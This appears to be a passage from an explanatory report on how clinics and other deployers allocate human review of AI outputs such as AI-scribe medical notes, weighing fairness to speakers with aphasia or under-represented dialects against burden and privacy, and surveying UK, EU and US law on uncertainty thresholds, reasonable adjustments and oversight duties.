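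Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend a minimum standard of performance for every group, which would be a workable compromise here. If the clinic decides that no group should have more than 22% of its notes wrong, it spends eight hours of review on patients with speech impairments and four on fluent speakers, leaving 22 wrong notes in the first group and 14 in the second. The clinic still has to justify the 22%, but it can explain that figure to both groups of patients.

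### When a check is a burden

All four allocations assume that a check helps the person whose output it covers, but a tax audit usually doesn't help the person audited. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2023) estimated that the US tax agency audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The agency doesn't collect taxpayers' race, so the researchers estimated it from names and addresses in data on about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits. Much of the gap arose among people claiming the earned income tax credit, which supports low-paid workers.

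The disparity depended on what the agency wanted its audits to find. Elzayn and colleagues calculated that choosing returns to find the most underpaid tax would not lead to higher audit rates for Black taxpayers. Choosing returns to avoid fruitless audits, or to find wrongly claimed credits instead of all underpaid tax, tended to raise their rate. A clinic makes a similar choice when it ranks notes by the chance of any error instead of by the harm an error would do, and either ranking can change who gets scrutinized even if it looks neutral.

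Reviews differ in who benefits when the checker finds a problem. An audit takes up the taxpayer's time and often ends in a bill, whereas a corrected medical note mostly helps the patient. Other checks can help or hurt the person reviewed. Rechecking a food-benefit case before payment can raise or lower the amount, and the household may wait either way. In hiring, a second look can help applicants the software rejected but can only hurt those it accepted.

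Even a helpful check may delay the patient's note to a specialist, and a reviewer who listens to the recording hears things the patient told only the clinician. The Guardian reported in July 2019 that contractors who checked the accuracy of Apple's voice assistant, Siri, regularly heard confidential medical information. If a clinic sends its worst transcripts to an outside reviewer, strangers will most often hear the patients whose transcripts have the most errors. The clinic can avoid this by having the clinician who was at the visit spend longer on the draft.

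Extra review can also expose people to prejudice. *Unheard in the Digital Age* (Amaechi-Okorie and Radeljić, 2026), a review that argues for better treatment of people with atypical speech, cites research in which listeners judged people who stutter as less competent because of how they spoke. A warning on the note of the man with aphasia could feed this prejudice if a later reader took it to mean that he was unreliable. The warning should therefore describe the transcript, and the clinic should remove it after the check.

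### The work of being misrecognised

People whom speech recognisers misunderstand already do a lot of unpaid correction. For *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Liang and Wassink (2026) surveyed 215 speakers of under-represented dialects in Atlanta, the Gulf Coast, Miami Beach and Tucson between 2023 and 2025. When a voice system failed, 82.8% repeated themselves, 26.5% imitated the assistant's way of speaking and 21.9% asked someone else to operate it. More than 70% slowed down or spoke louder at the three sites where the questionnaire listed those options. One Gulf Coast participant said, "I put on my white voice when I use it."

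Almost half (49.8%) said they stopped using the technology. Liang and Wassink describe this as complete discontinuation, but everyone in the study reported using voice technology regularly, so many of them probably gave up only on a particular task or device. The researchers recruited through flyers, online advertisements and community groups, so the percentages don't represent all speakers of these dialects.

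Participants often knew that the systems weren't built for people like them and still blamed themselves. A speaker in Tucson described always wondering "what am I doing wrong", and one in Atlanta said, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language." Amaechi-Okorie and Radeljić cite an experiment with 108 people in which a voice assistant's frequent errors lowered Black participants' self-esteem but not white participants'. People who think a failure is their own fault are unlikely to report it, which is another reason not to rely on complaints to direct review.

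A user can tell when a voice assistant plays the wrong song and try again, but a patient can't tell when an AI scribe has misheard a sentence, so the error stays in the record unless a clinician finds it. Reviewing the draft with the man with aphasia may correct more errors, but it also gives him a tiring task that fluent patients don't have. The clinic should offer him this review and let him decline.

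In Liang and Wassink's survey, 75.5% of participants were willing to give voice samples to improve recognition, and 63.3% would pay for a service that understood them better. Many would therefore accept some extra attention to their speech in return for better results, although letting a stranger hear a medical visit is a bigger sacrifice than recording a sample. Extra review is second best by the standard of Amaechi-Okorie and Radeljić, who want companies to design for varied speech from the start and describe this as a matter of equity, not accommodation.

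### Choosing by the recording instead of the group

A clinic could avoid some of these objections by basing review on features of the recording. A rule that sends every recording with long pauses to a second reader applies to anyone who pauses, including a fluent patient who is tired or upset. Staff can explain the rule without mentioning a diagnosis by saying that someone checked the recording because it was hard to transcribe.

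The objections about burden still apply to the rule. Speakers with aphasia paused far more than controls in the *Careless Whisper* recordings, so a pause threshold would flag people with aphasia far more often than others and expose them to more delay and loss of privacy. The software would also be measuring a sign of their disability, even if the clinic called it something else.

A feature that predicts errors badly is unfair in a different way. A clinic that chose the pause rule because it seemed neutral could help one disabled patient while overlooking another whose speech is slurred but not slow. The clinic could also let patients ask for a closer check, which would help those the rule misses who want one.

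Whether review is directed by features or by groups matters more in law. Directing it by race carries legal risks that directing it by audio quality does not. But the law often permits or even requires extra help for disabled people, so a clinic has less reason to avoid using a diagnosis to direct review.

### Withholding or flagging uncertain predictions in the UK

When a model's prediction is uncertain, a deployer can withhold it, so that a person decides without the model, or show it with a warning. *Unequal Uncertainty*, which Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues presented in September 2026, compares these designs under the UK's Equality Act 2010. Its examples are a bank deciding on loans and a judge using a prediction of reoffending.

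The analysis measures uncertainty by entropy. If a model gives a yes-or-no outcome a probability p, then

entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

This is 0 when the model is certain and reaches its maximum of 1 when p is 50%. If the bank sets a threshold of 0.9, it withholds or flags every prediction with a probability between about 32% and 68%.

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as race, sex or disability. The bank generally can't defend it by showing it had good reasons. Sargeant and colleagues think an uncertainty threshold is unlikely to count as direct discrimination, because uncertainty isn't a close enough stand-in for a protected characteristic. UK courts have generally looked for something like an exact match, as between pregnancy and being female. Uncertainty also depends on data quality, conflicts between features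 and how well the model fits.

Indirect discrimination is the greater risk. It occurs when a rule that applies to everyone puts people who share a characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Suppose the bank has less data on applicants from an ethnic minority, so its model's predictions about them are more often uncertain. If the bank withholds uncertain predictions, more of these applicants wait for a loan officer, whose decisions may be less consistent than the model's. Two people with similar finances then go through different processes because the bank has less data on one person's group.

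The bank could argue that withholding uncertain predictions prevents mistakes. But it would have to show that unaided staff really do make fewer mistakes in these cases, and that no less discriminatory option would achieve the same aim. Sargeant and colleagues suggest recalibrating the model, setting different thresholds for different groups or using a warning. They prefer the warning because it keeps all applicants in the same process and preserves whatever information the prediction contains. The existence of this option also makes withholding harder to justify. (Different thresholds by race would carry their own risk, since they would treat people differently because of race.)

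The warning is legally safer, but it may not lead to better decisions. A loan officer might refuse someone whom the model rated a good risk just because the rating was uncertain. *Unequal Uncertainty* cites work by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang as evidence that most lenders' overrides are no better than random or favour people who are already advantaged. That work examined bail judges, so it is more relevant to the reoffending example than to lending. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a reoffending score if it came with five written warnings. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that such warnings make judges much more sceptical, because judges have little ability to evaluate the tool and may anchor on its score.

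The preference for a warning carries over only partly to an AI scribe. When a bank makes a loan, nobody can know whether the borrower will repay it, so a loan officer may add little. But the man with aphasia has already spoken, and the clinician was there to hear him. Withholding a doubtful draft and having the clinician write the note takes longer, but it stops a fluent false sentence from influencing the clinician. If the clinician would otherwise trust the draft too much, withholding it could be better for the patient and easier to justify legally.

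UK data protection law can encourage token review. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, when a significant decision involves no meaningful human involvement, people have the right to be informed about it, challenge it and obtain human intervention. An organisation can avoid those duties by adding a reviewer, even one who approves almost everything, as long as the review counts as meaningful involvement. Sargeant and colleagues recommend that reviewers record why they agreed or disagreed with the model. These provisions of the Act do not require equal review for everyone.

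### Reasonable adjustments and the duty to investigate

*Unequal Uncertainty* doesn't discuss the part of the Equality Act that matters most to the man with aphasia. If a service provider's usual practice puts disabled people at a substantial disadvantage, the provider must take reasonable steps to avoid it. A disadvantage is substantial if it is more than minor or trivial. Providers must also plan for disabled people in advance, and can't charge them for the adjustment.

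A two-minute check of every note could be such a practice if it leaves patients with aphasia with noticeably worse records. The Act could then require a longer check for them, though the clinic might instead meet the duty by, for example, having the clinician write the note. Whether a step is reasonable depends on its cost and how well it would work, among other things. Fluent patients couldn't claim that the longer check discriminated against them, because the Act allows providers to treat disabled people more favourably.

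The Act has no such general exemption for race. It does allow proportionate "positive action" to help a group overcome a disadvantage, and a clinic might try to justify extra checks for an ethnic group that way. Choosing recordings to check by measured transcription quality would be legally safer, provided that any delay didn't unfairly affect the same group.

Public bodies must also consider how to eliminate discrimination and advance equality. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that a police force had breached this duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The court did not require proof that the software was biased. Sargeant and colleagues conclude that the duty applies both when a public body buys software and when it uses it. An NHS trust that relied only on a supplier's general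 assurances could therefore breach the duty, even if its scribe later proved to work equally well for everyone. The duty requires public bodies to investigate bias but doesn't require unequal review, though an investigation may lead to it.

### The EU AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The main oversight duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes many uses in hiring and some AI in regulated products. *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Oversight must be "commensurate with the risks", the system's autonomy and the context of use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to the tendency to trust it too much, and reject or reverse its output.

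The article doesn't require a deployer to review every person's output equally. It explicitly requires a second reviewer only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a match for a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions in law enforcement and border control. The rule requires more review for a risky use of AI, not for a particular group of people.

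The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the system's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, and monitor how the system works. Deployers may organise their own staff and resources to carry out the oversight measures that the developer specifies. Unequal review is therefore generally permitted, and it could be required if the instructions call for closer checks in certain conditions, such as when a recording is noisy or a speaker has a strong accent.

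These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, delayed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, they will apply from December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and from August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I. Many scribes that only draft notes may fall outside both groups, but a scribe that counts as a medical device could be high-risk if it needs approval from an outside body.

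The same regulation added Article 4a, which is already in force. It lets deployers use data that EU law specially protects, such as data about health or ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias in exceptional cases. The original Act gave this permission only to developers of high-risk systems. Article 4a also covers systems that aren't high-risk, so it can apply to a clinic with an ordinary scribe.

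The conditions are strict. The clinic must show that other data, including anonymised or synthetic data, wouldn't be enough. It must limit access, record why it needs the data, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. It also can't let other parties access the data. This is a serious obstacle for a small clinic, which might need to combine its records with other clinics' to detect a moderate difference in error rates. The article doesn't require deployers to look for bias.

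Article 4a suits an audit better than daily decisions about whose notes to check, because it requires the data to be deleted. A clinic may not need Article 4a for those decisions, since EU data protection law separately allows health professionals to use health data in caring for patients. A bank or employer would find it harder to justify keeping a list of customers or applicants with speech disorders.

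### Disability and health care rules in the United States

US disability law can require extra help for someone with a speech impairment. The Americans with Disabilities Act covers private doctors' offices and state and local government, and Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act covers organisations that receive federal money. Both require effective communication with disabled people and reasonable changes to ordinary practices, within limits such as undue burden. A clinic might therefore have to go through a visit summary with the man with aphasia even if it doesn't do this for other patients. It is less clear whether the requirement for effective communication covers a note that only other clinicians read.

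The Americans with Disabilities Act also bars people from claiming discrimination because they don't have a disability, so a fluent patient couldn't use the Act to demand the same extra check. Because disabled people can refuse an accommodation they don't want, offering closer review is safer than imposing it.

The Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Alexander v. Choate* shows the limits of what Section 504 requires. Tennessee wanted to cut the hospital stays it paid for from 20 days a year to 14. Among the hospital patients in its programme, 27.4% of those with disabilities had needed more than 14 days, compared with 7.8% of the others. The court allowed the cut because disabled patients still had "meaningful access" to the same benefit, and the law didn't guarantee them equal results.

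A clinic could argue that two minutes of checking for everyone is like 14 days for everyone. The comparison would work better if the two-minute check gave each patient a usable record. If reviewers can't correct most errors in the record of the man with aphasia in that time, he may not have meaningful access to what the check is supposed to provide. On this reading, Section 504 doesn't require equal error rates, but giving everyone the same review isn't a complete defence.

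Health care has more specific rules. In May 2024, the US health department issued a regulation under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act that bars discrimination through "patient care decision support tools". Covered organisations must make reasonable efforts to find out which of these tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. Both duties took effect in May 2025.

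It is uncertain whether this rule covers an AI scribe, which drafts a record and doesn't itself recommend treatment. Even if it does, a scribe that receives only sound may have no input that measures disability, so the duty to identify such inputs could fail to address the problem. The general ban on discrimination would still apply. If the clinic added software that used a patient's recorded speech disorder to choose notes for review, the clinic would be wise to document that the purpose was to reduce errors. The rule permits that kind of unequal review but doesn't expressly require it.

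The same 2024 health department regulation does require unequal review for machine translation. A qualified human translator must check a translation when accuracy is essential, when the text is critical to a patient's rights or access to care, or when the original is complex or technical. English-speaking patients need no such check because they can read the original. This legal duty closely resembles the proposal to direct review at errors that are more likely and more harmful.

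### Cases involving speech recognition

Legal disputes about speech recognition and disability have mostly concerned captions. In 2016, the US Justice Department found that the University of California, Berkeley, had violated the Americans with Disabilities Act by offering free online lectures that some disabled people couldn't use. One problem was that automatic captions were too inaccurate for deaf viewers. In 2017, the university removed more than 20,000 recordings from public view. This was levelling down, because other viewers lost the lectures without any gain for deaf viewers. Berkeley settled the case in 2022 by agreeing to make its future online content and most of its existing content accessible, so no court decided how accurate automatic captions have to be.

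In March 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union and other lawyers filed a complaint with Colorado's civil rights agency and the federal employment commission on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman who worked for the software company Intuit. She had applied for a promotion and completed a video interview on a platform made by HireVue. The complaint alleges that Intuit refused her request for human captioning and that automated assessment of her speech, which software may misunderstand, put her at a disadvantage. She didn't get the promotion, and the feedback she received included advice to practise "active listening". Both companies denied the allegations, and HireVue said that Intuit hadn't used its AI assessment in the interview.

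The request for human captioning is the part of the two disputes most relevant to unequal review. The applicant wanted a person to do her captioning, instead of the software used for others, because she expected the software to fail. If disability law entitled her to a human captioner, a patient with aphasia would have a stronger argument for a human check that fluent patients don't get.
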